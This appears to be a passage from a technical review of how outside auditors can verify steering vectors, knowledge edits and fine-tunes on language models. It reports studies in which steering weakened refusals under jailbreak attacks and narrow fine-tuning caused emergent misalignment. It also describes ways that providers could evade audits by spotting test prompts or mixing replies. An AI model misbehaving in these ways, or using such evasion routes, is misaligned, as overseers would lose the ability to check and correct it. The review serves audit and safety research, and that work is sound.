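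Other steering vectors can make a model more or less safe. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used the method of Panickssery and colleagues to make vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion weights on 100 harmful requests, both as written and with two simple attacks. Depending on the vector, the requests' success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. Without an attack, the shifts were usually below 15 points.

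Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful. The company in the flattery case would subtract a sycophancy vector, which might make its model safer but could also make it less useful to customers with ordinary requests. In the Qwen models, a vector that strengthened refusals of harmful requests also sharply increased refusals of harmless ones.

Unlike Ong and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicts its effect on safety. In five of their six models, similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how much the vectors changed the success of one attack. In the smallest model, it explained 2%. Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B and got opposite results on it, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement. But the studies used different sets of vectors and measured different things. Ong and colleagues had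 a judge score how strictly the model refused borderline requests without an attack, while Li and colleagues counted harmful answers under attack.

Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. In the five larger models, this reduced the vectors' average effect on safety by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may recreate the part they removed. An auditor could reasonably treat a strong overlap with the refusal direction as a warning, but a vector with no overlap would still need testing.

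### Why exam scores miss most of this

People who argue that steering has few side effects often cite tests of general knowledge. For example, *From Weights to Activations* (2026) cites work by Panickssery and colleagues as evidence that steering can change sycophancy about as effectively as fine-tuning while preserving general knowledge, and takes this as a sign that steering is specific.

General knowledge may simply be the wrong place to look. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three models to remove refusals, reduce invented facts or reduce social bias. They then measured everything else on 18 datasets. Their summary of the side effects, which they call entanglement, is the typical size of the change on the $n$ datasets that the vector was not meant to affect:

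$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d^{\text{original}}\right)^2}$$

Because the changes are squared, a gain on one dataset can't cancel a loss on another. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10.

Entanglement on reasoning tests stayed below 2% in every case. It exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B, and was about 5% in the other two models, on moral and political judgements and on social behaviours (flattering agreement, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations). The worst result for a social behaviour was a 76% decline. Vectors meant to reduce invented facts moved political answers by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. An auditor who tested such a vector only on school and university questions would probably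 have missed the political shift.

The size of the side effects depends heavily on how a developer chooses and applies a direction. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Dropping this filter often more than doubled the entanglement when they steered the model's tendency to refuse or to invent facts. Steering only when the prompt resembled the target situation brought entanglement back down substantially, though it worked poorly for bias. Conditional steering also gives the auditor more to check, because the declared edit includes a rule for when it applies.

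Writing the edit into selected weights can also help. In a new comparison on Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues compared their Steer2Edit method with methods that steer individual attention heads or activations. Steer2Edit resisted 88.2% of attacks and kept an average score of 28.0% on three tests of common sense, code and mathematics. A run-time method that resisted 87.5% of attacks averaged 16.0% on the same tests. Each method chose its own components, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of editing weights from the benefit of choosing better places to edit.

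### Knowledge edits and the facts around them

If an edit makes a model output "Marie Curie discovered krypton", the model should also answer "Marie Curie" when asked who discovered krypton, and it should still give her correct birthplace. Researchers call an edit's effects on related facts "ripple effects". An edit can fail by not changing related facts that should change, or by changing facts that shouldn't.

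The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes RippleEdits, the benchmark that made this problem well known. ROME and similar methods reliably changed the intended fact but averaged below 50% on related facts. They did worst on logical consequences and on questions that combine the edited fact with another fact.

Newer editing methods have fixed only part of this. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits about well-known people and things. AlphaEdit scored 1.00 for preservation, while MEMIT scored 0.07. On other facts about the same subject, AlphaEdit scored 0.60 and MEMIT 0.22. But on logical consequences, AlphaEdit scored only 0.21 and MEMIT 0.19. Both scored zero on one of the two kinds of combined question.

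MEMIT looks much less destructive in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which used the same kind of edits on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Preservation was perfect in both models, but the scores for logical consequences were again low, at 0.19 and 0.06. The preservation test counts only edits that took hold, which may partly explain the difference. An auditor given a company's preservation score would therefore need to know which edits the company left out.

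*ThinkEval* (2025) tests longer chains of related facts. ROME preserved 69% of the related facts in Llama 3 8B and 67% in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 89% and 87% for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's less disruptive edits also left more of the old knowledge recoverable. In Qwen2.5, the benchmark's score for leakage through implied facts rose from 0.108 for one-step chains to 0.497 for five-step chains. If a company had used such an edit to remove a customer's address, an auditor would have to ask the model about the neighbours and the nearest station as well as the address.

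Developers can try to close these gaps by also editing the facts that follow from the changed one. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes a version of AlphaEdit that uses logical rules to work out which other facts should change, then edits them all together. The company would then have to declare every extra fact, making the edit less brief and so less easy to check than it was supposed to be.

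Damage also accumulates with repeated edits. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) edited medical knowledge in a small Llama 3 model, one edit after another, and tested the model on general exam questions. Scores fell severely with ROME and MEMIT, including on subjects outside medicine, but stayed fairly stable with AlphaEdit. The choice of method affected scores more than the length of the edited text did. AlphaEdit is thus the least damaging of the three by most of these measures, but it leaves the traces that auditors find hardest to decode.

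### Refusals lost in harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has the longer record of unexpectedly damaging safety. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that a handful of deliberately harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets could also weaken it. Xiong and colleagues present the effects of their compliance and JSON vectors as the steering equivalent of this second result.

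Later work has found similar losses in training on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even as both become less likely. If the preferred answer's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected answer's from 0.08 to 0.01, the preferred answer goes from 1.25 times as likely as the other to five times as likely. The training appears to be working, but the remaining 0.12 of probability has moved to answers that nobody rated. According to Xiong and colleagues, Razin and colleagues showed in 2025 that those answers can mean the opposite of the preferred one, and that a model trained this way to refuse unsafe requests can end up less safe.

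In earlier studies cited by Siu and colleagues, RLHF made models more sycophantic, more politically biased and less truthful. In others, fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models less fair and more prone to toxic language. Similarly, the Kashmiri fine-tune weakened refusals in Egler and colleagues' tests.

A company could weaken its model's refusals without using any harmful examples, whether it fine-tuned the model on polite support conversations or steered it towards more helpful answers. An auditor would have to test refusals in both cases.

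### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow fault to unrelated behaviour is called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes it from an ordinary loss of refusals, because an emergently misaligned model may still refuse a direct harmful request while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions. An auditor who tested only refusals could therefore miss it.

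After Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, the model's share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The label "financial advice" would describe the training data accurately, but it wouldn't lead an auditor to expect problems in conversations about other subjects.

Reversing the damage is harder than causing it. Herbster and colleagues steered the misaligned model towards honesty with a vector computed from the original model. Honesty rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, well above its starting level, but 20.8% to 24.2% of the answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that, in models that process images as well as text, a second round of fine-tuning on harmless answers reduced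 misalignment more than steering did but still left a considerable amount. A company that says it has corrected a faulty fine-tune has changed the model twice, so an auditor would want to compare the result with the model from before the first change.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that steering vectors, like fine-tuning, can cause emergent misalignment. The paper also notes that others have produced it with a single rank-one LoRA, which an auditor could write down as briefly as a knowledge edit. Whether narrow bad behaviour spreads seems to depend more on what the developer adds to the model than on whether they add it as a vector or as new weights.

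### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning in one test

The results so far are hard to compare because each study used its own models and measures. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tests 23 methods with a single suite. Nineteen are forms of steering, from averaged vectors to small trained networks that produce a new vector for each request. The other four are two kinds of prompting, LoRA, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The paper does not cover RLHF or knowledge edits.

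The task was to make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights bring a given concept into their answers, for up to 500 concepts. The suite has eleven measures of side effects, which cover relevance to the instruction, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following exact instructions, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, harmful answers under attack and unnecessary refusals. For each measure $j$, the loss is the drop in the score divided by the width of its scale $s_j$, and the overall side effect is the average:

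$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{y_j^{\text{original}} - y_j^{\text{changed}}}{s_j}$$

The sign is reversed for measures where a higher score is worse, so a value of 0.10 means that the model got worse by an average of a tenth of the scale per measure.

No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without causing larger side effects. The strongest method, A-PSR, raised the concept score in the larger model by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average loss of 0.12. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. Vectors computed by averaging or similar statistics had worse trade-offs than trained ones. Yang and colleagues also weighted the eleven measures in a million random ways, and prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, it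 remained unbeaten in about 90%.

There is much less data for the comparison with fine-tuning. LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning are each reported at a single strength, so there is no curve showing how damage changes with effect, and the researchers ran ordinary fine-tuning on only 20 concepts to save computing time. The clearest figures come from a part of the suite that tests English instructions. The table shows how much each method raised the concept score and lowered relevance and fluency, all on scales from 0 to 2.

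| Method | Concept gained, 2B | Relevance lost, 2B | Fluency lost, 2B | Concept gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Fluency lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| A-PSR (trained steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
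| Averaged steering vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

In the larger model, A-PSR had a much stronger effect than LoRA for about the same losses. The averaged vector had little more than half of LoRA's effect and reduced relevance twice as much. This weakens the transparency claim, because the averaged vector is the steering method of the two that an auditor can recompute. A-PSR trains a direction at every layer and a gate that sets the strength for each token, so it can't be described by a single vector, layer and strength.

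Ordinary fine-tuning reduced relevance the most in both models, but its figures cover only 13 concepts in one model and 15 in the other, compared with 50 for the other methods. A shorter training run might have reduced relevance less. Part of the loss also comes from the task itself, because the training examples included the concept whether or not it suited the question.

Side effects often grew when instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. In the smaller model, the averaged vector's loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and LoRA's rose from 0.30 to 0.47, while the intended effect hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning lost about as much relevance in the other languages as in English, but it also lost some of its intended effect. If the customer-service company answers Spanish customers, an audit in English could find that the edit works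 but underestimate its side effects.

### Whether edits have fewer side effects or more measurable ones

The evidence does not support a general claim that edits have fewer side effects than fine-tuning. Steering vectors have weakened refusals, shifted political answers and changed dozens of unrelated behaviours at strengths that left the text fluent. Of these studies, only Yang and colleagues' suite compares many steering methods with both LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning, and the result depends on which steering method is compared with which kind of training. Nobody has repeated the 67-behaviour measurement on fine-tunes, so it isn't known whether a typical fine-tune would have more or fewer than 22 to 33 side effects.

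A stronger argument is that the side effects of steering are easier to measure. An auditor who can adjust the strength of the company's vector can send the same prompts at several strengths and see which behaviours change with it. With the design used by Ong and colleagues, this takes 96 × 20 = 1,920 answers for one vector, which is a modest amount of work. Because the rest of the model stays the same, the auditor can attribute a steady trend to the vector rather than to a habit the model already had.

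Reversing the steering vector can also help check whether a side effect depends on the vector's direction. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved a model's general-knowledge score, but any small disturbance could have done this by luck. When they reversed the vector, some of the gains disappeared or became losses, so the specific direction was probably responsible.

Much of this advantage comes from having the original model to compare with. An auditor who has the weights from before and after a fine-tune can scale the weight difference in the same way, as Xu and colleagues did, and send the same prompts. Without the original weights, the auditor can't do this for a fine-tune or for an undisclosed steering vector that the company has written into the weights. Steering at run time is easier to check because the server already contains the original model, so the company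 only has to let the auditor switch the vector off. Even an auditor who sees only the model's outputs could use such a switch.

The auditor can't learn from the switch which behaviours to measure. Nothing about a JSON vector suggests testing for harmful answers, nor does financial advice suggest testing conversations on other subjects. For a declared vector, the forecast from the unsteered model can suggest some candidates, but it can only rank behaviours that somebody has already defined and trained a probe for. Researchers have not yet shown that such forecasts work for fine-tuning.

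## Confirming which change a deployed system is running

Auditors test a vector's label and side effects on a copy of the model, so those tests can't show whether customers get the same change. To check that, auditors have to compare the declared change with the deployed system, often through the same interface that customers use.

### Why replies alone can't tell an edit from a fine-tune

In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo proves that an intervention at run time and a change to the weights can produce exactly the same outputs. The proof starts with a model that gives each possible next token $w$ a probability $P(w)$, and with any other set of probabilities $Q(w)$ that a company might prefer. The serving software can turn one into the other by adding a correction to each token's score just before the model picks a token:

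$$s(w) = \ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

A model exponentiates its scores to get probabilities, so adding $s(w)$ to each score multiplies that token's probability by $Q(w)/P(w)$, which gives $Q(w)$. This works as long as the original model gives some probability to every token the company wants. Another company could train a model whose weights produce $Q(w)$ without a correction.

Sampling a system's replies can't always show whether a company adjusted the model's scores or fine-tuned its weights. Suppose a model begins every reply with either "Great" or "Your", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and two companies want 0.3 and 0.7. The first adds ln(0.3/0.8) = −0.98 to the score for "Great" and ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 to the score for "Your". This changes the scores from −0.22 and −1.61 (the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2) to −1.20 and −0.36 (the logarithms of 0.3 and 0.7). The second fine-tunes its model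 until the weights give the same probabilities. Each system would start about 300,000 of a million replies with "Great", and a larger sample wouldn't help to tell them apart.

The correction in this proof acts on output scores, and Camargo only asserts that the result extends "conceptually" to activation steering. It does extend to a vector added at every token, because adding the vector is equivalent to changing a bias, and a model with its bias trained to the same value would give the same replies to every prompt. Many fine-tunes, however, have no steering vector that matches them exactly.

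An auditor has reason to care whether a deployed system uses a steering vector or fine-tuning, even if customers don't. The company can turn off a steering vector at any time, and two systems that agree on every prompt the auditor tried may still differ on others.

The proof covers only systems with identical outputs, so an auditor can still notice when a system's outputs differ from what they should be or from what they were last week. If the auditor can run the declared system and its replies don't match the served ones, the declaration is false, whatever caused the mismatch.

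### Detecting a change through the interface

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical question about whether two piles of replies come from the same model. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference model, then counts the positions at which two replies to a prompt match. With $k$ as the average count for each kind of pair, the test statistic is

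$$D = k_{\text{ref,ref}} + k_{\text{served,served}} - 2\,k_{\text{ref,served}}$$

If two reference replies match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two served replies match at 22, and a reference reply and a served reply match at 15, then $D$ is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If both sets of replies come from the same model, $D$ is close to zero.

With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 77.4% against models that were watermarked or quantised (stored at lower precision to save money). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024, audits costing less than a dollar each found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published.

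A dishonest provider could recognise repeated test prompts and answer them with the declared model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed their test to look like normal traffic. The auditor sends 100 prompts from real conversations, once each. For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 replies with their own copy of the declared model, then ranks the served reply among them by how unusual its words are. If the models are the same, the served replies should be spread about evenly across the ranks.

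Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that a provider sent to a substitute model, from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. Average power was 0.86 to 0.90 against hidden jailbreak instructions, 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit quantisation, and 0.05 to 0.13 against 8-bit quantisation, the last barely above the false-alarm rate. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 500 examples became detectable during the first pass through the data. The test needs a local copy of the declared model, which limits it to open models unless the company hands over its weights. Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider who knows how it works.

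An auditor without reference weights can compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in return, and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary even when the provider has changed nothing, because a busy server groups requests differently each time, so the test compares the average of ten earlier requests with the average of ten later ones. On 290 slightly altered models, it scored a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for model equality testing. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking every hour would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146.

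The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was harder to detect with every method tested, because it moves the weights less. After 256 steps on a small Qwen model, LoRA had moved the weights about 250 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had.

Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities at all. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from the tokens alone by looking for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. If the scores of the two tokens differ by $d$, the model picks the higher one with probability

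$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how much randomness the company allows. Suppose a small update moves $d$ from 0 to 0.01. At $T = 1$, $p$ rises from 50% to 50.25%, which nobody would notice. At $T = 0.001$ it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few requests are enough to see it.

The auditor finds such prompts by sending many short ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. With five prompts and three requests for each, the test scored a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time, or 87% when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Running this test hourly costs about $2.20 a year. The search found usable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial services, though on some of these services the auditor had to pay for extra reasoning tokens.

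Both methods found changes in live services that providers had mostly not explained. Tracking log probabilities on 189 services for over four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, which users might expect to be stable. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service converts tokens into text. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The undecided prompts revealed eight lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days. A public notice confirmed one of these, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

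In the flattery case, an auditor could record such prompts on the day of the audit and check them daily afterwards. The published tests don't include steering vectors, but a vector strong enough to change a model's tone should disturb the model's scores more than one step of fine-tuning does. The test could miss an edit that starts after the first token or applies only to some customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also warns that dishonest providers can evade audits by spotting test prompts or by randomly mixing replies from two models.

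### An undocumented difference between two Gemini releases

Knowing that two systems differ doesn't tell an auditor how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tried to describe the differences between two versions of a model from their replies alone. They sent both versions 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences within each pair of replies, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis. The researchers then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

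They applied this to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, comparing the stable release with a preview from September 2025. The stable version wrote in a more conversational, narrative style, and the preview used more structure. A direct count confirmed this, with tables appearing in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's, and mathematical typesetting in 5.2% and 11.1%. Google had documented neither difference, and it isn't possible to tell from the replies what caused them.

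The same approach missed an assumption that researchers had fine-tuned into a Gemma model, that its user is a woman. A method based on a sparse autoencoder missed it too. Both methods found side effects, such as shorter and less detailed replies. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and the model never stated it. If the warranty pitch appeared only when a customer mentioned a broken appliance, an auditor using general prompts could miss it in the same way.

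### Replaying replies on a trusted copy

An auditor who has the declared weights and vector can check individual replies. Replies to the same prompt differ mainly because serving software chooses tokens partly at random. Most of it adds a random number $g_i$ to each token's score $\ell_i$, multiplied by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

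The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the seed to recompute which token the declared system should have picked. In the two-token example, suppose the temperature is 1 and the random numbers are 0.1 for "Great" and 0.9 for "Your". The original model's totals are −0.12 and −0.71, so it picks "Great". The less flattering system's totals are −1.10 and 0.54, so it picks "Your". If the company declared the less flattering system and the reply began with "Great", the auditor would have evidence against the declaration.

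One mismatch proves little, because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different replies when it was run 1,000 times on the same prompt with no deliberate randomness. In their own tests, however, an honest provider and the verifier agreed on more than 98% of tokens. They could identify 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly from 300 tokens, or from two if the provider also sent compressed fingerprints of its activations. The fingerprints can't replace the seed, because a provider could write any text it liked and then compute matching fingerprints.

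This check would suit a declared steering vector, because the auditor can include the vector in the trusted copy. *DiFR* does not test that case. If the company stored the seeds, the auditor could also check replies that customers have already received, so the company could not give the auditor's prompts special treatment. The non-identifiability proof still applies, so a fine-tune with the same output scores as the steered model would also pass.

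### Repeating an edit

An auditor with access to the served weights can compare the weights themselves as well as the model's behaviour. A computed edit follows a formula, so the auditor can apply that formula to the original weights and compare every number in the result with the company's file. In the two-by-two example, ablation left 0.60 in the last position, so if the company's file has 0.65 there, something else has changed.

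The same check on a whole model takes little compute. In Llama 2 7B, the matrices that write into the travelling list hold about 2.1 billion weights. Ablation takes about four arithmetic operations per weight, or 8.4 billion in total, which is fewer than the model needs to process a single token. The company must state its number format and the order of its calculations, because both affect rounding. A common 16-bit format stores 0.6 as 0.6015625, so an auditor who rounds at a different stage may get a different last digit throughout the file.

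If every weight matches, the auditor also knows that the weights file contains no undeclared change. The same check works just as easily for LoRA fine-tuning, because the company can hand over the two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the auditor can compute $W + BA$.

An auditor can check where an averaged steering vector came from by recomputing it from its prompts, but has to repeat the training to check the origin of a LoRA or a trained steering vector. Checking a ROME edit also means repeating an optimization, because its output vector comes from gradient descent.

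### Repeating a training run

Each step of training depends on all the earlier ones. To repeat it exactly, an auditor needs the data in its original order, the random numbers, the training algorithm's running averages, and matching hardware and software. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built a system that collects these during training. The company saves the complete state every few steps and seals a record of each step with a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the record. The auditor chooses steps at random only afterwards, then restores the nearest saved state and repeats the training from there.

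Replaying 2,100 steps of LoRA training on models with 7 to 14 billion weights reproduced every number exactly. Earlier schemes accepted small numerical differences, and an attacker can hide gradual changes within that tolerance. However, the calculations that guarantee identical results and the record-keeping slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts.

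In one test, a Qwen model was trained for 100 steps with three planted violations, including a false report of how much the weights had changed at step 35. The auditor sampled ten steps to check and stopped after 145 seconds, when it caught the false report. Training had taken 363 seconds, so even this partial audit took 40% as long.

Checking a sample of steps can miss a violation. If $k$ of $N$ steps are bad and the auditor checks $s$, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

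$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s}\bigg/\binom{N}{s}$$

An auditor who checks ten steps at random in a run of 200 has a 5% chance of including a bad step if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. Replaying the steps before each chosen one raises the chance somewhat. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by favouring steps with unusual reported values. For the same chance of success, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but lengthened it by 38% when the company had skipped updates. They set the number of checks knowing where the violations were, which a real auditor would not know.

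A successful replay shows that the company trained on the data it recorded, but the auditor would still have to read the support conversations to check that the data was harmless. RLHF would probably be harder to replay than these LoRA runs, because the model generates new answers during training and the auditor would have to reproduce those too.

### Proofs that keep the weights and data secret

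Both kinds of repetition require the company to show the auditor its weights, which it may refuse to do. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes LoRA as the natural starting point for proofs of training, because LoRA trains only a small addition to the model and leaves the large model fixed.

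In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated proofs for single steps of LoRA training, each on one example, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each proof took between 122 and 249 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. Producing the commitments, which lock in the hidden numbers so that the company can't change them later, took another 156 to 554 seconds. The auditor could verify the result in under four seconds.

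If the proving times add up, proving one pass through 5,000 support conversations would take about 16 days for the smallest model and 46 for the slowest. A company could use more processors and combine the proofs for many steps into one certificate, but proving the training would still take far more computation than the training itself.

Another kind of proof skips the training steps and certifies a property of the finished model, such as its score on inputs that the auditor chooses. It takes less computation, and the amount doesn't grow with the length of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computation needed for proofs of training at the sizes of 14 models with up to 13 billion weights, by measuring individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results. A certified score comes closer to answering the target question than the identity question, because many different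 changes could produce the same score.

Companies could also prove that a particular reply came from a particular model. The systems Karvonen and colleagues reviewed in 2025 were too slow for this, with one taking 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, newer systems avoid repeating work for every token by proving a whole reply at once. An ablation is one matrix formula, so proving it should take much less computation than proving thousands of training steps. However, these systems were built for training and inference and have not been tried on edits.

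### Changes that a company can make after the audit

An auditor can easily repeat a steering edit, but that shows little about what the company will serve tomorrow, because the company can change the steering strength at any time or for any customer. Camargo describes a hypothetical system that uses the same weights for everybody but steers more strongly when a user's profile suggests they are open to persuasion.

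Secure hardware could tie the declared software to the system that is running. The hardware measures what it has loaded and signs a statement that an outsider can check. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* proposes a signature over five things:

$$R = \text{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta),\ H(\mathcal{I}),\ H(\mathcal{S}),\ H(C),\ t\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash, $\theta$ the weights, $\mathcal{I}$ the rules for intervening at run time, $\mathcal{S}$ the sampling settings, $C$ the serving code and $t$ the time. For a steering edit, $\mathcal{I}$ must include the vector, the layer, the strength and any rule that varies the strength between customers. Camargo adds a signed log of every change, so that an auditor could see when the company altered a setting. The paper proposes this design but doesn't build it, so it gives no running costs. The auditor would also have to trust the hardware's maker. A signature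 shows which rules ran, but not whether they do what the company says.

| Change | What the auditor needs to rebuild it | Does a hash of the weights cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at run time | Original weights, vector, layer, strength and rule for applying it | No |
| Computed edit written into the weights | Original weights, vector, strength and formula | Yes |
| LoRA merged into the weights | Original weights and the two thin matrices, or the full training record to confirm their origin | Yes |
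| Full fine-tuning or RLHF | Original weights and the full training record | Yes |

A LoRA that the company keeps in a separate file belongs with run-time steering, because the software can load it for some requests and not for others. This part of the audit depends on whether the change is in a fixed file, regardless of whether the company trained it.

When a computed edit is written into the weights, an auditor can verify it by applying the declared formula to the original weights and hashing the resulting file. If that hash matches the one in the hardware's signed statement, the served weights differ from the originals only by the declared edit. The arithmetic takes seconds, and the auditor doesn't need the training records that verifying a fine-tune would require. If no law or contract gives the auditor access to the original weights, the company could run the calculation on secure hardware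 and share only the signed result.

A vector that applies only after the user's prompt, or only when a classifier detects flattery, can't be converted exactly into a bias, so the company would have to approximate it and test again. The hash of the weights also can't rule out a second vector added by the software, so the auditor still has to inspect the serving code. That inspection is simpler than it would be for a steered model, because the auditor only has to check that no step alters the activations, rather than work out when such a step applies and how strongly.

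## What access outside auditors get

An auditor can recompute an ablation in seconds, but only with the original weights. Most other checks on a changed model also require something the company can withhold, such as activations, serving code or training data. Much of what an auditor can verify therefore depends on laws, codes of practice and contracts.

### The case for looking inside the model

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are too weak a basis for an audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test prompts can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the customer-service system stops giving compliments, the auditor can't tell whether the model has stopped writing them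 or a filter is deleting them.

An auditor with internal access can search for failures more efficiently. The auditor can use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output, to find a prompt that makes the model misbehave. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such searches on open models and trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. An auditor can also change the activations directly to look for faults that no known prompt triggers, or fine-tune a copy of the model to bring out abilities that earlier training had hidden.

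Casper and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. Suppose an auditor worries that a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. Testing its replies can only show that it didn't do so on the prompts tried. The evidence would be stronger if a classifier reading the model's activations could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, because a model can't adapt to something it doesn't represent. But a capable model will probably represent a user's stated politics whether or not they affect its answers, so in most audits this test would be inconclusive. A classifier may also find no difference because it is a poor classifier.

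Their argument for process records fits the flattery announcement more closely. They write that auditors can better judge a developer's attempt to fix a flaw when given the fine-tuning data and both the old and new weights. For a steering edit, the equivalent would be the vector, the prompts used to create it and the unsteered model.

Later experiments support only part of this case. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* needed only the model's outputs, so auditors searching for an unknown behaviour don't always need internal access. The case is stronger when auditors are confirming a change the company has declared, because the model's replies alone may not show whether the company steered the model or trained it.

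### Leaks, trade secrets and staff time

Developers' main objection is that access leads to leaks. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and competitors could learn how it was made. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that even with limited access, outsiders can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how between them. Companies also need staff to set up and supervise access.

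Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. A developer's own employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since rivals regularly try to hire them. Casper and colleagues also suspect that some developers resist access because an audit could expose weak performance or poor risk management.

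Auditors may not need a copy of the weights. With what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, the auditor sends a test to the company's servers, which run it on the real model and return only the results. The auditor can first develop the test on a mock model. This access would be enough for most tests of whether a steering vector matches its label.

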